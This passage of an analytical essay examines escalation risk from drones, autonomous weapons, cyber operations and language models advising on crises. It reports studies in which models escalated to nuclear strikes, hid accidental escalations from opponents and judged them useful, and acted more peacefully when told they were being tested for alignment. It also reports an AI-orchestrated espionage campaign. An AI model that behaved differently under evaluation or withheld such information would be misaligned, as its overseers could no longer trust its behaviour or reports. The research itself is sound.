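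Larger games are possible. *Human vs. Machine* (2024) had 107 national security experts play out a fictional crisis between the United States and China, although its main purpose was to compare them with language models.

Lin-Greenberg's games ended when the team made its recommendation. Katunia never responded, so the games tested one step of escalation, not a cycle. The players were military planners, but elected leaders usually make such decisions and may care more about public opinion. The players also knew that Katunia had deliberately shot at an unarmed aircraft that people were flying by remote control, so they didn't have to wonder whether a machine had made a mistake.

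The calming effect may also encourage states to shoot down drones. In another of his war games, Lin-Greenberg found that players were more willing to shoot down a rival's drone if they didn't expect retaliation. In a later book, quoted in MIT SHASS's *How drones are altering contemporary warfare*, he writes that drones "create new rungs on the escalation ladder". States can use these rungs to avoid larger steps or to take steps they would not otherwise have taken.

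### Shootdowns between states

Two real incidents in 2015 allow a rough comparison between how a government responds to losing a drone and to losing a crewed aircraft. In October, Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace, and Russia publicly ignored it. A month later, Turkey shot down a Russian jet with a crew, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. The same two governments were involved both times, but we can't be sure that the crew explains Russia's stronger response. The jet was also the second Russian aircraft Turkey had shot down in two months, and Russia may have been losing patience.

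Even the loss of many lives does not always lead to an attack. In 1969 North Korea shot down an American reconnaissance plane, killing 31 people. The United States mobilised large forces but did not go to war.

The case people cite most often is Iran's destruction of the Global Hawk in June 2019. The drone cost $130 million, far more than the Predator in Lin-Greenberg's games, but President Trump said "We had nobody in the drone" and that a crew would have made "a big, big difference". The World's *Ladder theory part I* (2022) credits the absence of a crew with preventing a broader war.

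The Forge uses the same incident to argue that drones cause escalation. It argues that Iranian commanders took a risk they would probably have avoided if the aircraft had carried a crew. These claims are compatible, because one is about Iran's decision to shoot and the other is about Trump's decision not to bomb. The two accounts differ on the net effect, which depends on how often Iran would have shot at crewed aircraft instead, and a single incident can't show that.

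The incident also only partly matches the games. Trump ordered a strike over an uncrewed aircraft, which none of the four teams that lost a drone had recommended. He had roughly a day between the shootdown and the planned attack, and he changed his mind near the end of it. People made the important decisions on both sides. If his first order had been irrevocable, the loss of a drone would have led to airstrikes.

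In March 2023 a Russian fighter collided with an American MQ-9 Reaper over the Black Sea while trying to dump fuel on the drone's sensors. The Forge treats the collision as another case of escalation encouraged by the absence of a crew. That reasonably explains the Russian pilots' recklessness, but the United States protested and did not retaliate with force. Crews on the ground were flying the Reaper remotely, and American leaders did not have to respond within minutes.

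Leaders had less time to respond when Russian drones entered Poland in September 2025. About twenty crossed the border over several hours one night, and Polish and Dutch fighters shot some down. Poland asked for consultations with its NATO allies and did not attack Russian forces. Russia denied that it had planned to hit targets in Poland. Pilots and commanders could decide what to do about each drone. A battery programmed to fire back at the place the drones came from could have launched an attack before Poland's leaders had decided whether to order one.

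The fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025 escalated even though both sides used drones. India struck targets in Pakistan on 7 May, after gunmen had killed 26 people in Kashmir the month before. Both countries then sent large numbers of drones across the border, and the fighting grew to include missile attacks on air bases before a ceasefire on 10 May. Leaders had days to decide whether to continue, and for most of that time they chose to. The drones can't fairly be blamed for the escalation, since air strikes and shelling had already killed people. But the episode doesn't support the idea that a conflict will stay limited once both sides are using drones.

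These incidents are a biased sample. A government is more likely to shoot at a drone when it expects its rival to let the matter drop, so drone shootdowns would tend to end quietly even if the lack of a crew had no effect on the victim's response. Lin-Greenberg's games avoid this problem because he chose at random who lost a drone. The games and the real cases have opposite weaknesses, so it is somewhat reassuring that most of them support the same conclusion.

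### Autonomous strikes in Ukraine

The first deaths caused by fully autonomous drones may have occurred around 2024, during a test near Bakhmut in eastern Ukraine. The claim comes from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, head of the Ukrainian drone manufacturer Aero Center, who described the test to *New Scientist*. According to *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026), ten drones took part and at least two soldiers died.

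UNIAN's *Україна провела випробування, під час якого повністю автономні дрони знищили російських військових*, a Ukrainian news report based on one by Ars Technica, describes a test in which Aero Center's quadcopters flew to the front line and then switched to a "Terminator" mode, in which they were to find and attack any target in a set area. Piloted drones later found a couple of dead Russian soldiers, and Kokhanovskyy's side inferred that the autonomous drones had killed them.

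That inference could be right, but soldiers near Bakhmut could have died in many other ways. Kokhanovskyy also makes drones for a living, so he has an interest in showing that they work. Small Wars Journal (2026) reports that Kyiv has not confirmed the test, and that Ukraine officially fields no system able to select and engage targets without human involvement. If his account is accurate, people chose the area and when to launch, but nobody approved the individual attacks or could veto them.

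The evidence for the Russian strike on Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 is better. The original *New York Times* report, Kramer's *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (2026), cites local air-defence officials who say Russia has been testing autonomous drones on petrol stations and military recruitment centres in the city. In this strike, operators sent the drone to a petrol station and its software apparently picked out the propane tanks.

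The drone never reached the tanks. According to Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*, it hit the wall of an apartment building and exploded near people sheltering there. So the software had not selected the three victims. They died because an attack on something else went wrong, which also happens with piloted drones and artillery shells. The strike is evidence that Russia is letting software choose targets, but it provides little evidence of how well the software chooses them.

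Investigators had several reasons to think that the drones were autonomous, and some are stronger than others:

- The drones carried cameras but no antennas. That rules out a pilot with a radio link, but a drone that flies to fixed coordinates doesn't need an antenna either.
- Two recovered drones contained Nvidia Jetson Orin minicomputers, which sell for a few hundred dollars. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS calls the module the best proof that Russia was experimenting with autonomous AI. But similar modules have turned up in several other Russian weapons, so the hardware alone doesn't show what this one was doing.
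- Ukrainian officials said that the module was not encrypted, and that its code showed which kinds of target the drone had learned to recognise and attack. This is the most direct evidence, though it depends on the word of officials from a country at war with Russia.

Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the investigation, notes that the photographs do not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three civilians. But Ukrainian officials had found similar wreckage before the July attack, and the evidence as a whole is strong.

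People still decided to strike the station, but a machine apparently selected which part of it to hit. Colonel Serhiy Minaiev, who commands air defences in Zaporizhzhia, was less exact when he said that "machines are making decisions to strike".

With most AI-guided drones in the war, an operator picks the target and software guides the drone through the final seconds, even if jamming cuts the radio link. Both armies now use such drones routinely. But Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's former defence minister, said that its forces were also testing systems in Crimea that select targets independently.

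These strikes show that the technology exists and that armed forces will use it, but not how it would affect a crisis. Russia and Ukraine had been fighting a full-scale war for years, and Ukraine was already using force against Russia every day, so a strike on a petrol station can't show whether such weapons would start a war. There was also no automated force on the other side to return fire.

### When the machine decides the response

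The calming effect of drones in Lin-Greenberg's games may not extend to autonomous weapons. Players held back because they learned that nobody had died and decided that losing a machine didn't justify a war. In terms of the feedback model, they chose a low response gain based on what they had lost. Software that returns fire whenever it detects an attack uses the gain its programmers set, whether the attack destroyed a drone or killed a crew.

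Programmers could try to copy human restraint, for example by forbidding a swarm to attack a crewed ship in response to the loss of a drone. The swarm would then need to know which ships had crews, and an adversary with a mixed fleet might have good reasons to hide that. The rule would be especially hard to apply to submarines.

Restraint also takes time. Lin-Greenberg's teams talked for up to half an hour, and several considered harsher options before rejecting them. Trump needed most of a day. If two swarms destroy each other in twenty seconds, people can show restraint only afterwards, when they decide whether to extend the fighting. The evidence from drone shootdowns is relevant to that decision, but they would be responding to the loss of a whole swarm rather than a single aircraft. A government in that position may feel vulnerable as well as angry. Lin-Greenberg expects restraint to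 weaken as losses mount, particularly if they seriously reduce what a country's forces can do, and countries with few drones may reach that point sooner.

His experiments also put people on the side that lost a machine, whereas people attacked by an autonomous weapon may lose relatives or soldiers. The Forge reports that in the 2020 war over Nagorno-Karabakh, the narrow view from drone cameras and an overload of data contributed to Azerbaijani attacks on civilian areas. It reports that both sides went on to fire at population centres, so the use of uncrewed aircraft did not prevent escalation.

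Leaders' response to a fight between machines may therefore depend on whether people are close enough to be hurt. Both governments might treat the loss as an expensive accident if two swarms destroyed each other over empty water. But if a drone hit a frigate and killed sailors, the frigate's government would be closer to the position of the three teams that lost an MC-12, all of which recommended strikes.

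## How do AI models behave when they are given crisis decisions?

In several experiments since 2024, researchers have given language models, programs that write text in reply to a prompt, the role of a leader in a crisis. Armed forces are interested in using such models as advisers and planners. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) cite a July 2023 Bloomberg report that the US Department of Defense was testing five of them on military planning. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. But Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* that models could influence those decisions through the assessments and options that reach a leader.

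The software that fires a ship's defensive guns is usually much narrower than a language model, so experiments on language models are weak evidence of how two autonomous swarms would react to a glint of sunlight. They are better evidence of what might happen if commanders relied on such models for advice or let them plan operations.

### Early simulations and comparisons with people

Rivera and colleagues ran simulations of eight invented countries, loosely based on real ones, with one language model controlling all eight in each simulation. They tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama 2 and GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without the usual training in following instructions and avoiding harm. Over 14 turns, each representing a day, the countries chose from 27 actions that ranged from trade talks to a nuclear attack. After each turn, GPT-3.5 wrote a summary of the consequences. Each simulation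 began with an invasion, a cyberattack or no conflict, and the researchers scored it by the severity of the countries' actions.

All five models escalated in some form, often suddenly, and most did so even when the simulation began without a conflict. The countries tended to start arms races, and in rare cases a model chose to use nuclear weapons. Peaceful actions were still more common than escalatory ones, according to a summary in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026). These models are now several generations old. The same model also played every country, so if it tended to answer an arms build-up with a larger one, every country shared that tendency.

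*Human vs. Machine* compares AI models with human players, which Rivera and colleagues did not do. Its sample grew from 107 national security experts to 214. The experts played in 48 teams as advisers to an American president during a crisis near Taiwan. They first recommended rules for using a new AI weapon. Then they learned that the president had used it, that it had misfired, and that there were casualties in China's maritime militia. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o played the same game separately, with 80 simulated games for each set-up.

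The researchers compared how often the experts and the models chose each of 21 actions, rather than calculating one escalation score. GPT-3.5 did not differ significantly from the experts on 16 actions, GPT-4 on 10 and GPT-4o on 9. All three models were more likely than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon. But GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to use the AI weapon, though only for automated targeting. The models were therefore not uniformly more aggressive than the experts.

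Some of the models' behaviour would worry anyone who wanted their advice. GPT-3.5 chose to fire at Chinese vessels more often when the briefing included the president's priorities, even though one of them was to avoid escalation. This may be because the top priority was to protect American lives. Describing the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to the simulated teams' choices. The researchers found a "farcical harmony" in the discussions that the models wrote for their teams, whereas the human teams in Lin-Greenberg's drone games disagreed.

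*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik et al., 2026) compared six newer models, including ChatGPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with teams of students in four simulations. Three of these were geopolitical crises with two rounds of decisions. In the first round, the models chose the same action as the students between 25 and 54 per cent of the time. In the second, this fell to between 16 and 33 per cent, and every model chose significantly more severe actions. The students' choices also became more severe, so the scenarios may have encouraged escalation. The models mostly justified their choices in terms of cooperation and stability even as they escalated, so an officer who read only the justifications might think the advice was milder than it was.

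### Nuclear crises between newer models

The most detailed study of models facing each other is Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). He had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play 21 games totaling 329 turns. Each model led one of two invented nuclear superpowers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960.

On each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's next move, announced what it intended to do and then chose an action, which could differ from the one it had announced. Both sides moved at the same time. The 30 possible actions ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne gave each action a hidden score between −95 and 1,000, with a limited nuclear strike at 450. The side that chose the higher-scoring action usually gained territory, and a large enough lead ended the game. Nuclear-level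 actions carried a 5 to 15 per cent risk of an accident that moved the action up by one to three steps. Only the side that had the accident knew it was unintended.

Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 95 per cent of the games, but this figure is probably too high. It counts every action scoring 450 or more, including two that are threats to launch a larger attack, and it also appears to include accidents. All-out nuclear war occurred three times, and Payne says only one of these, by Gemini, was deliberate.

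None of the models chose any of the eight concession options, even when they were losing. The mildest action they chose was to return to their pre-crisis positions, which they did 45 times. Using or threatening nuclear weapons also rarely made the opponent back down. In the 28 cases where a model did so (an action at or above 450) and the game continued, the opponent de-escalated on the next turn only four times.

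### How GPT-5.2 reached a nuclear strike

One game between GPT-5.2 and Gemini shows how a model arrived at such a move. In the briefing, the opponent was trying to overthrow the government, and defeat would mean prison or execution for its leaders. The game would end after turn 20, and the side with more territory would win.

On turn 17, GPT-5.2 announced that it would move tactical nuclear weapons forward, and did so. On turn 18, it announced a nuclear threat but carried out only a conventional assault. Before turn 19, Gemini noted this mismatch and forecast that GPT-5.2 would fear Gemini's nuclear superiority and order an all-out conventional mobilisation instead of using nuclear weapons.

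With only one turn left after this one, GPT-5.2 wrote that it was "currently losing on the only victory metric". It expected Gemini to expand its nuclear attacks, and wrote that failing to match them would leave it open to coercion and a coup. It announced and chose several tactical nuclear strikes "strictly limited to military targets", an action that scored 725, while Gemini had forecast one that scored 100. An accident then turned the limited strikes into an attack on the enemy's capital and population centres.

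Payne attributes the all-out war to the accident in his main text, but writes in some footnotes that GPT-5.2 chose it. The main text is more convincing, because both the announcement and the explanation describe limited strikes. But the explanation may not reveal why GPT-5.2 chose limited strikes. Payne made the models write their assessments before choosing, yet in other games GPT-5.2 wrote that its position was getting worse and still did little about it.

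Deadlines seem to have affected GPT-5.2's results. It lost all four of its games against the other models in scenarios without a deadline, and won six of eight in scenarios with one. If deadlines made no difference, the chance that all six wins would fall in the deadline games is about 3 per cent. But the deadline games also had different storylines, and GPT-5.2 faced Gemini, the weakest player overall, more often in them. Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios.

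Some of the deadline scenarios also pushed the models towards nuclear weapons. In the one GPT-5.2 was playing, it was briefed that "all options must be considered" when the alternative was national annihilation. In another, both sides were told that whoever struck first would probably survive, and that success required "decisive nuclear action". If a model follows such a briefing, that is only weak evidence that it is inclined to start a nuclear war.

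### How much the task shapes the answer

Payne's rules may also explain why no model made a concession. A side that withdrew while its opponent advanced would lose territory, and the models were not rewarded for keeping people alive. But the rules did not force them to escalate. When GPT-5.2 played against itself, the game ran for all 40 turns and neither side went beyond announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons.

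The models' training data may also have influenced the games, since Payne notes that it includes Cold War writing that treats tactical nuclear weapons as usable. His briefings gave one side a young, Harvard-educated president and the other an unpredictable party leader, so a model might have associated them with Kennedy and Khrushchev and continued a familiar story. Payne replies that each model played both sides and kept its own style, which shows that the briefings didn't determine everything. But they clearly had some effect, because when Gemini called its "intuitive with bravado" style a deliberate tool, it was repeating the briefing's description of the leader it was playing.

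Jensen and colleagues tested eight models, including GPT-5.2, on a much larger scale. Experts in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. The researchers varied which country the model was advising and how they described the crisis, and asked each question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the escalation questions, the models could choose not to escalate, or to threaten or use either conventional or nuclear force. Each model chose to threaten or use nuclear force in between 8 and 23 per cent of its answers, and none chose to use it in more than 2 per cent.

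Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, found far more willingness to launch. His nine models advised a nuclear-armed country in the last round of a game against an opponent that could not retaliate. The prompt said that the leadership expected to win and that a nuclear launch would bring immediate victory, but did not mention civilians. All three studies included GPT-5.2, with very different results:

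| Study | Situation | What GPT-5.2 did |
|---|---|---|
| Payne | Crisis without a deadline | Reached 450 or above in 17% of games |
| Payne | Crisis with a deadline | Reached 450 or above in 100% of games |
| Jensen and colleagues | One multiple-choice question | Chose nuclear use in under 2% of answers |
| Touchent | Last move, no retaliation possible, prompt in English | Launched in 100% of runs |

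Payne's results differ from those of Jensen and colleagues partly because Payne counted whole games, while Jensen and colleagues counted single answers. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, so the two sides together made about 31 choices. If each choice had an independent 2 per cent chance of being a nuclear strike, 47 per cent of such games would include at least one strike. A small risk in each decision can therefore become a large risk over a crisis, especially if software makes many decisions in a short time.

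Jensen and colleagues and Touchent both recorded single decisions, so differences in counting cannot explain the gap between their results. Touchent set up his game so that launching was always the winning move, and his result mainly shows that GPT-5.2 would make that move. An army that described a real crisis to a model purely as a contest to win might get similar advice.

Changes that should not matter to the decision also affected the models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 per cent of Touchent's English runs and in none of the Japanese ones, although it was already winning and had no need to launch. When Touchent added an instruction to the English prompt telling the model to reason in English, the rate rose to 93 per cent. With an instruction to reason in Japanese, it was 37 per cent. GPT-5.2 launched nearly every time in both languages.

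Models often gave different answers when asked the same question again. In the escalation scenarios of Jensen and colleagues, all five answers agreed for only 43 per cent of the questions. For 24 per cent, a model chose a nuclear option in some answers and a non-nuclear option in others. This is a problem for Payne's study, which usually ran each pairing of models only once in a given scenario. The distinct personalities he describes, such as Claude the "calculating hawk", might look less distinct if each game were run twenty times.

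Models also respond differently when told they are being tested. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, how willing they were to start a war, on a scale from 0 to 100. He varied the war's chance of success, domestic support, civilian and military deaths, and economic cost. In half of the 12,800 trials, he added a sentence saying that he was testing the model for alignment with human values. This sentence lowered average willingness from about 21 to 7, and every model became less willing. The chance of success was the most important factor for 17 of the models without the sentence, but civilian deaths were the most important for 12 with it.

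A safety test could therefore make a model look more peaceful than it would be in use, while calling the exercise a game might make it look more aggressive. Touchent called it a game because several models refused to answer direct questions about nuclear use. Rivera and colleagues told their models that their actions would have real consequences and did not mention a simulation. We don't know which of these framings produces behavior closest to that of a model an army had connected to real intelligence reports.

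### Machines interacting, but not at machine speed

The simulations by Rivera and colleagues and by Payne let machines respond to each other without a person in between. Payne's results suggest that escalation depends on both players. In a scenario about keeping allies' trust, Claude and Gemini reached a score of 850 against each other, GPT-5.2 and Claude reached 575, and GPT-5.2 never exceeded 125 against itself. This fits the feedback model, but Payne reports only one game for each of these pairings, so chance could explain some of the difference.

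The accidents in Payne's games are more worrying. They happened in 18 of the 21 games, and although the instructions invited the models to consider telling their opponent about them, no model told its opponent that an escalation had been unintended. The opponents took accidents for deliberate aggression. After one of Claude's accidents, GPT-5.2 described its opponent as having "a consistent escalation bias". Some models wrote that an accident had usefully made them look more dangerous. Commanders who want a model to help them explain a mistake to an adversary may have to order it to do so.

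None of these crisis studies varied how much time the models had to decide, so they did not test whether machine speed causes escalation. A turn represented a day in Rivera and colleagues' simulations and had no fixed length in Payne's. Payne's deadlines reduced the number of turns left, but not the time to think during a turn. In terms of the feedback model, these studies provide some evidence about the response gain, but not about the effect of shortening the interval between responses.

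A language model that reasons at length would also be too slow to control a close-range swarm that has to respond within a fraction of a second. Payne's models wrote about 780,000 words, or nearly 1,200 for each choice, which would take about 12 seconds even at 100 words a second. Such a swarm would need simpler software. But language models could still shorten the time governments spend on advice and planning, since they are much faster than a cabinet meeting.

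*Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* (2025) reports that language models consistently shortened their reasoning when a prompt put them under time pressure. The researchers couldn't tell whether the models had some grasp of passing time or only associated words like "quick" with "brief". If the same happens in a crisis, an officer who asks for a quick answer may get a less careful one, even when there are hours to spare. We don't know whether it would also be more aggressive.

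These studies also don't show how people would respond to a model's advice. People might reject a recommendation to strike, or accept it too easily because of automation bias. In the two studies that included people, the participants made their decisions without seeing the models' recommendations.

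## Does automated cyber conflict escalate in the same way?

There is more evidence about cyber conflict than about fights between drone swarms, because states have been breaking into each other's networks for decades. They have almost never answered a cyber operation with force, even though a flash war might seem most likely in cyberspace, where code can reach another continent in a fraction of a second. But people made most of the important decisions in those cases, so the record is reassuring about automated operations only if the reasons for restraint still apply when software makes those decisions.

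### What automated defences do

Automated defences can respond to an intrusion in several ways, from raising an alarm to attacking the intruder's computers.

| Action | What the software does | Likely harm if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Flags unusual traffic, such as hundreds of connections opening to one machine | A false alarm or a missed attack |
| Block | Refuses the suspicious traffic | Legitimate users lose access |
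| Isolate | Disconnects the defender's own infected machines | Part of the defender's own service stops |
| Deceive | Leads the intruder to false files | The intruder acts on false information |
| Act in another network | Disables the machine the attack seems to come from | Damage to a bystander or another state |

Defenders often can't wait for a person to detect, block or isolate an attack. If a worm, a program that copies itself from computer to computer, doubles the number of infected machines every minute, one infected machine becomes two after one minute and about a thousand after ten. Software might disconnect the infected machines within one minute, while a technician might need ten. Wrongly blocking or disconnecting a machine mostly hurts the defender's own users, so the defender can automate these actions and deal with mistakes afterwards. In the feedback model, these actions have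 a response gain close to zero.

Deception also happens inside the defender's network, but it could still mislead another government. Acton (2020), in *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation*, notes that a state could feed misinformation to an intruder in its networks. If false files described missile movements, the intruder might think the state was preparing for war.

Only acting in another network can directly provoke another state, and speed usually matters least for that action. Once the defender has blocked an attack, it loses little by taking an hour to decide whether to hit back. One reason to hit back is that attackers can alter their code to get past a filter, so disabling the source may also stop the next version. But the attacker needs time to write that version and can launch it from a different machine. Waiting is harder when a flood of traffic is too large to filter, because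 disabling the machines that send it might bring the quickest relief, though the defender could also ask internet providers to disconnect them.

### Firing back at the wrong party

In 2014 the former contractor Edward Snowden said that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had been developing a program called MonsterMind. The Christian Science Monitor's *NSA planned automated cyberwarfare program* reports that it would have watched for signs of foreign attacks and counterattacked without human involvement. Programs that only blocked attacks had existed for decades.

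The evidence for MonsterMind is thin. Snowden described the program the year after he left his job, and he didn't specify whether a counter-attack would disable the attacking computer or only the malicious tools on it. The NSA declined to discuss the details. Zetter (2014) wrote in *Meet MonsterMind, the NSA Bot That Could Wage Cyberwar Autonomously* that it was unclear whether the program existed. The case illustrates what an automated counter-attack might look like, but it doesn't establish that anybody has built one.

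Snowden's main worry was that attackers route their traffic through other people's machines. Someone in China could make an attack appear to come from Russia, he said, "and then we end up shooting back at a Russian hospital". The cryptographer Matt Blaze told Zetter that nobody would build such a system without knowing this, because nearly all attacks work that way. Even so, a system that identified the source correctly 99 per cent of the time and fired back 1,000 times a year would hit the wrong party about ten times a year.

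The defender also has to know what else depends on the machine it disables. Zetter writes that when Microsoft shut down two botnets (networks of hijacked computers), it also disabled thousands of unrelated web domains, even though people had planned the operation.

During a crisis, misidentifying the source of a cyberattack is both more likely and more dangerous. In February 1998, the United States was preparing to bomb Iraq when it discovered that someone had broken into its military networks. According to Acton, the White House official Richard Clarke recalled that the government "assumed" Iraq was responsible. The intruders were teenagers from Canada, Israel and the United States. Investigators had time to find this out. Software programmed to retaliate against the most likely attacker would have attacked Iraq at once.

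### Code that spreads beyond its target

Self-spreading code is already autonomous in the sense that nobody approves each new victim. NotPetya, which Russia released in Ukraine in 2017, spread to companies around the world. *Cyber Operations as Imperfect Tools of Escalation* (Borghard and Lonergan, 2019) describes it as the most expensive cyberattack up to that time, with an estimated total cost of $10 billion. Maersk and FedEx reportedly lost $300 million each.

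No government treated NotPetya as an act of war, so code can spread automatically and do enormous damage without starting a spiral of escalation. But only the attack was automatic. The victims' governments had time to identify the source and decide what to do, and they were reacting to financial losses rather than deaths. NotPetya is weak evidence about what would happen if the victims also had software that retaliated.

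Designers of a cyberweapon can limit the damage it does even when it spreads beyond its target. Stuxnet, the American and Israeli program that attacked Iran's nuclear facilities, infected computers around the world but physically damaged only centrifuges at Natanz. Borghard and Lonergan explain that its designers had reportedly tailored it to a particular model of industrial controller there. Tailoring it this way required detailed knowledge of the target.

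Acton argues that such knowledge is hard to get, because the attacker must understand both the target network and whatever else is connected to it. The attacker also can't safely rehearse on the real target, because a weapon soon becomes useless once it is discovered. Simulations help only as far as the intelligence behind them is accurate. The owners of two opposing swarms have a similar problem.

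### Espionage that looks like an attack

The most dangerous misunderstanding would involve the networks that control nuclear weapons. Two imaginary states, Blue and Red, illustrate Acton's argument. During a conventional war, Blue breaks into Red's nuclear command network solely to see whether Red is preparing to launch. Red finds the malware and has to work out what it is for.

Working out what the malware can do may take longer than Red's leaders think they have. Even if analysts find that it can only copy data, Blue could use the same weakness to install more destructive malware until Red has found and closed it. Blue could also use the copied data to locate and attack Red's missiles. Red knows from finding the malware that some of its defences have failed, whereas it normally can't tell whether its camouflage has worked against a satellite. If Red then disperses its missiles or issues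 a nuclear threat, the escalation is inadvertent.

Blue might cause the same alarm without intending to target Red's nuclear forces. According to Acton, every nuclear-armed state except the United Kingdom has missiles, aircraft or other delivery systems that can carry either nuclear or conventional weapons. The United States also uses some of the same warning and communication systems for both. Malware that Blue intended for conventional forces could therefore end up in a nuclear network. Malware found in a nuclear network might also come from a third country. China, Russia and North Korea all have reasons to break into American nuclear networks, so if the United States found malware there during a confrontation with one of them, another might have planted it.

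Acton thinks a false alarm could arise even without an intrusion. If Red believes Blue could hide a cyberattack completely, finding no evidence of one won't reassure Red, and it may blame Blue when an old component fails. Technicians who would otherwise take the blame for the failure have a further reason to suspect sabotage.

No cyber incident has led to nuclear use, and it is hard to say how likely one is to do so. In *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons*, Lindsay (2019) writes that adversaries have reasons to penetrate nuclear command systems in peacetime and in war, but that gaining remote access is difficult. In *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, Jacquelyn Schneider complains that far too much of the literature rests on unfounded hypotheses about what cyber operations can do and how leaders would react.

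Schneider hypothesizes that the risk depends on how a state builds its network. A network with a few central hubs is efficient, but an enemy that can disable one hub may be confident of crippling the whole system, which makes a deliberate first strike more tempting. A network with many small hubs and alternative routes is harder to cripple, but if it also carries traffic for conventional forces, its complexity makes accidents and misunderstandings more likely. Schneider expects a dense network like this to be the most resilient if it is used only for nuclear forces, but also the most expensive and least efficient.

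### Why states have rarely answered with force

Brandon Valeriano and colleagues studied cyber incidents between rival states from 2000 to 2014. According to Borghard and Lonergan, Valeriano's team found that rivals tended to respond only to minor incidents, and that most responses were within one step of the original act in severity. Borghard and Lonergan know of only two cases of a state using force in response to cyber operations, a US drone campaign against the Islamic State in 2015 and an Israeli airstrike on Hamas cyber operatives in 2019. Neither escalated the wider conflict, but neither target was a state that could respond on the same scale.

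Borghard and Lonergan explain this restraint mainly by the limits of cyber weapons:

- A suitable weapon may not be ready. Attackers have to find a way into the particular system they want to disable, and gathering the intelligence may take a hundred times as much effort as the operation itself. Even a finished weapon doesn't last. General Paul Nakasone, who led US Cyber Command, said in 2019 that its tools rarely lasted six months.
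- The damage is usually limited or temporary. A 2015 attack on Ukrainian power companies cut off 225,000 customers for several hours. By comparison, Hurricane Sandy left more than 8.5 million people in the United States without power in 2012, some of them for weeks, and about 50 people died because of the outages.
- Using a cyber weapon has a price. The victim can fix the weakness it exploited, and the attacker may lose access that it was also using for espionage.
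- Bombing someone in response looks disproportionate when nobody has died.

The first of these reasons means that cyber conflict does not always move at machine speed. Code runs almost instantly, but a campaign stops whenever the defender closes a weakness and the attacker has to find another. Borghard and Lonergan expect these pauses to give leaders time to cool down and explain their intentions.

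Public attitudes may also limit escalation. Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider surveyed Americans about attacks that had the same effects but used different means. Respondents were much more reluctant to escalate after a cyberattack than after a conventional or nuclear one. Schneider suggests that cyberattacks don't arouse the same emotions. This resembles the American officers' milder reaction to losing a drone in Lin-Greenberg's experiments. But the survey measured opinions about hypothetical attacks, and leaders who have intelligence reports and allies to consider might decide differently.

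In 2019, President Trump launched cyberattacks on Iran instead of airstrikes, which suggests that cyber operations can even replace more dangerous attacks. But because governments keep their cyber operations secret, the record probably leaves out some retaliation. Healey and Jervis, whose study gives the fullest account of how this restraint could break down, point out that few officials know both what their country is doing to others and what others are doing to it.

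### When restraint could fail

Healey and Jervis (2020), in *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability*, accept that cyber operations have mostly relieved pressure so far, but they doubt that this will last, because the record comes from a period without a severe crisis between great powers. They argue that growing aggression in cyberspace could itself cause a crisis, and that governments in a crisis that began elsewhere might use cyber weapons they had held back.

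A cyber weapon that exploits an unknown weakness may stop working as soon as the enemy fixes it. Borghard and Lonergan argue that this short life makes escalation difficult to sustain. Healey and Jervis's most troubling argument is that it also encourages early surprise attacks, since a government that expects war anyway may want to use its best weapons before it loses them. Both effects are plausible. The first should matter more when leaders want to save their tools for later, and the second when they think they may not get another chance to use them. In Schelling's terms, a government that waits by mistake loses more when its weapon is about to expire.

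Healey and Jervis also draw a less comforting lesson from the survey by Kreps and Schneider, which is that if Americans would not answer a cyberattack with force, an enemy may conclude that it can launch one at little risk. The survey can't settle this, because Kreps and Schneider did not ask potential attackers what response they would expect. But an enemy that expects restraint could be encouraged to launch an attack large enough to provoke a forceful response.

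Researchers still disagree about whether small attacks lead to larger ones. Healey and Jervis tentatively think they do, partly because defence, espionage and preparation for attack look similar in cyberspace. They cite the growth of the central US cyber force from 25 people in 1998 to at least 6,200 in 2018, along with bolder operations by several countries. But a larger force is a poor measure of escalation, since states also became far more dependent on computers over those years. American strategy since 2018 has been based on the idea that constantly disrupting adversaries' operations can make cyberspace more stable. In *Persistent Engagement and the Illusion of Cyber Equilibrium*, Healey and Snyder (2026) doubt that it will do so in the long run.

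The two camps disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Borghard and Lonergan also consider escalation more likely when the stakes are high, and warn that a state without a suitable cyber weapon might then turn to force. The Atlantic Council's *What do we know about cyber operations during militarized crises?*, written with a possible crisis over Taiwan in mind, noted that nobody had experience of cyber operations in a military crisis between two nuclear-armed peers. The evidence is therefore weakest for the kind of crisis that matters most for crisis stability.

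### Would software show the same restraint?

AI is most likely to weaken the restraint that comes from slow preparation. In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic reported, in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used its Claude model to try to break into about thirty organisations and had succeeded in a few cases. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, while people intervened at perhaps four to six important points in each campaign. Claude's reported findings sometimes included login details that didn't work.

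Outsiders can't verify most of these figures, and the campaign was espionage, not sabotage. People also still made the decisions that could most easily limit escalation, such as which targets to attack. But the campaign suggests that a small team can attempt many intrusions at once, which would weaken Borghard and Lonergan's argument that states often have no suitable weapon ready.

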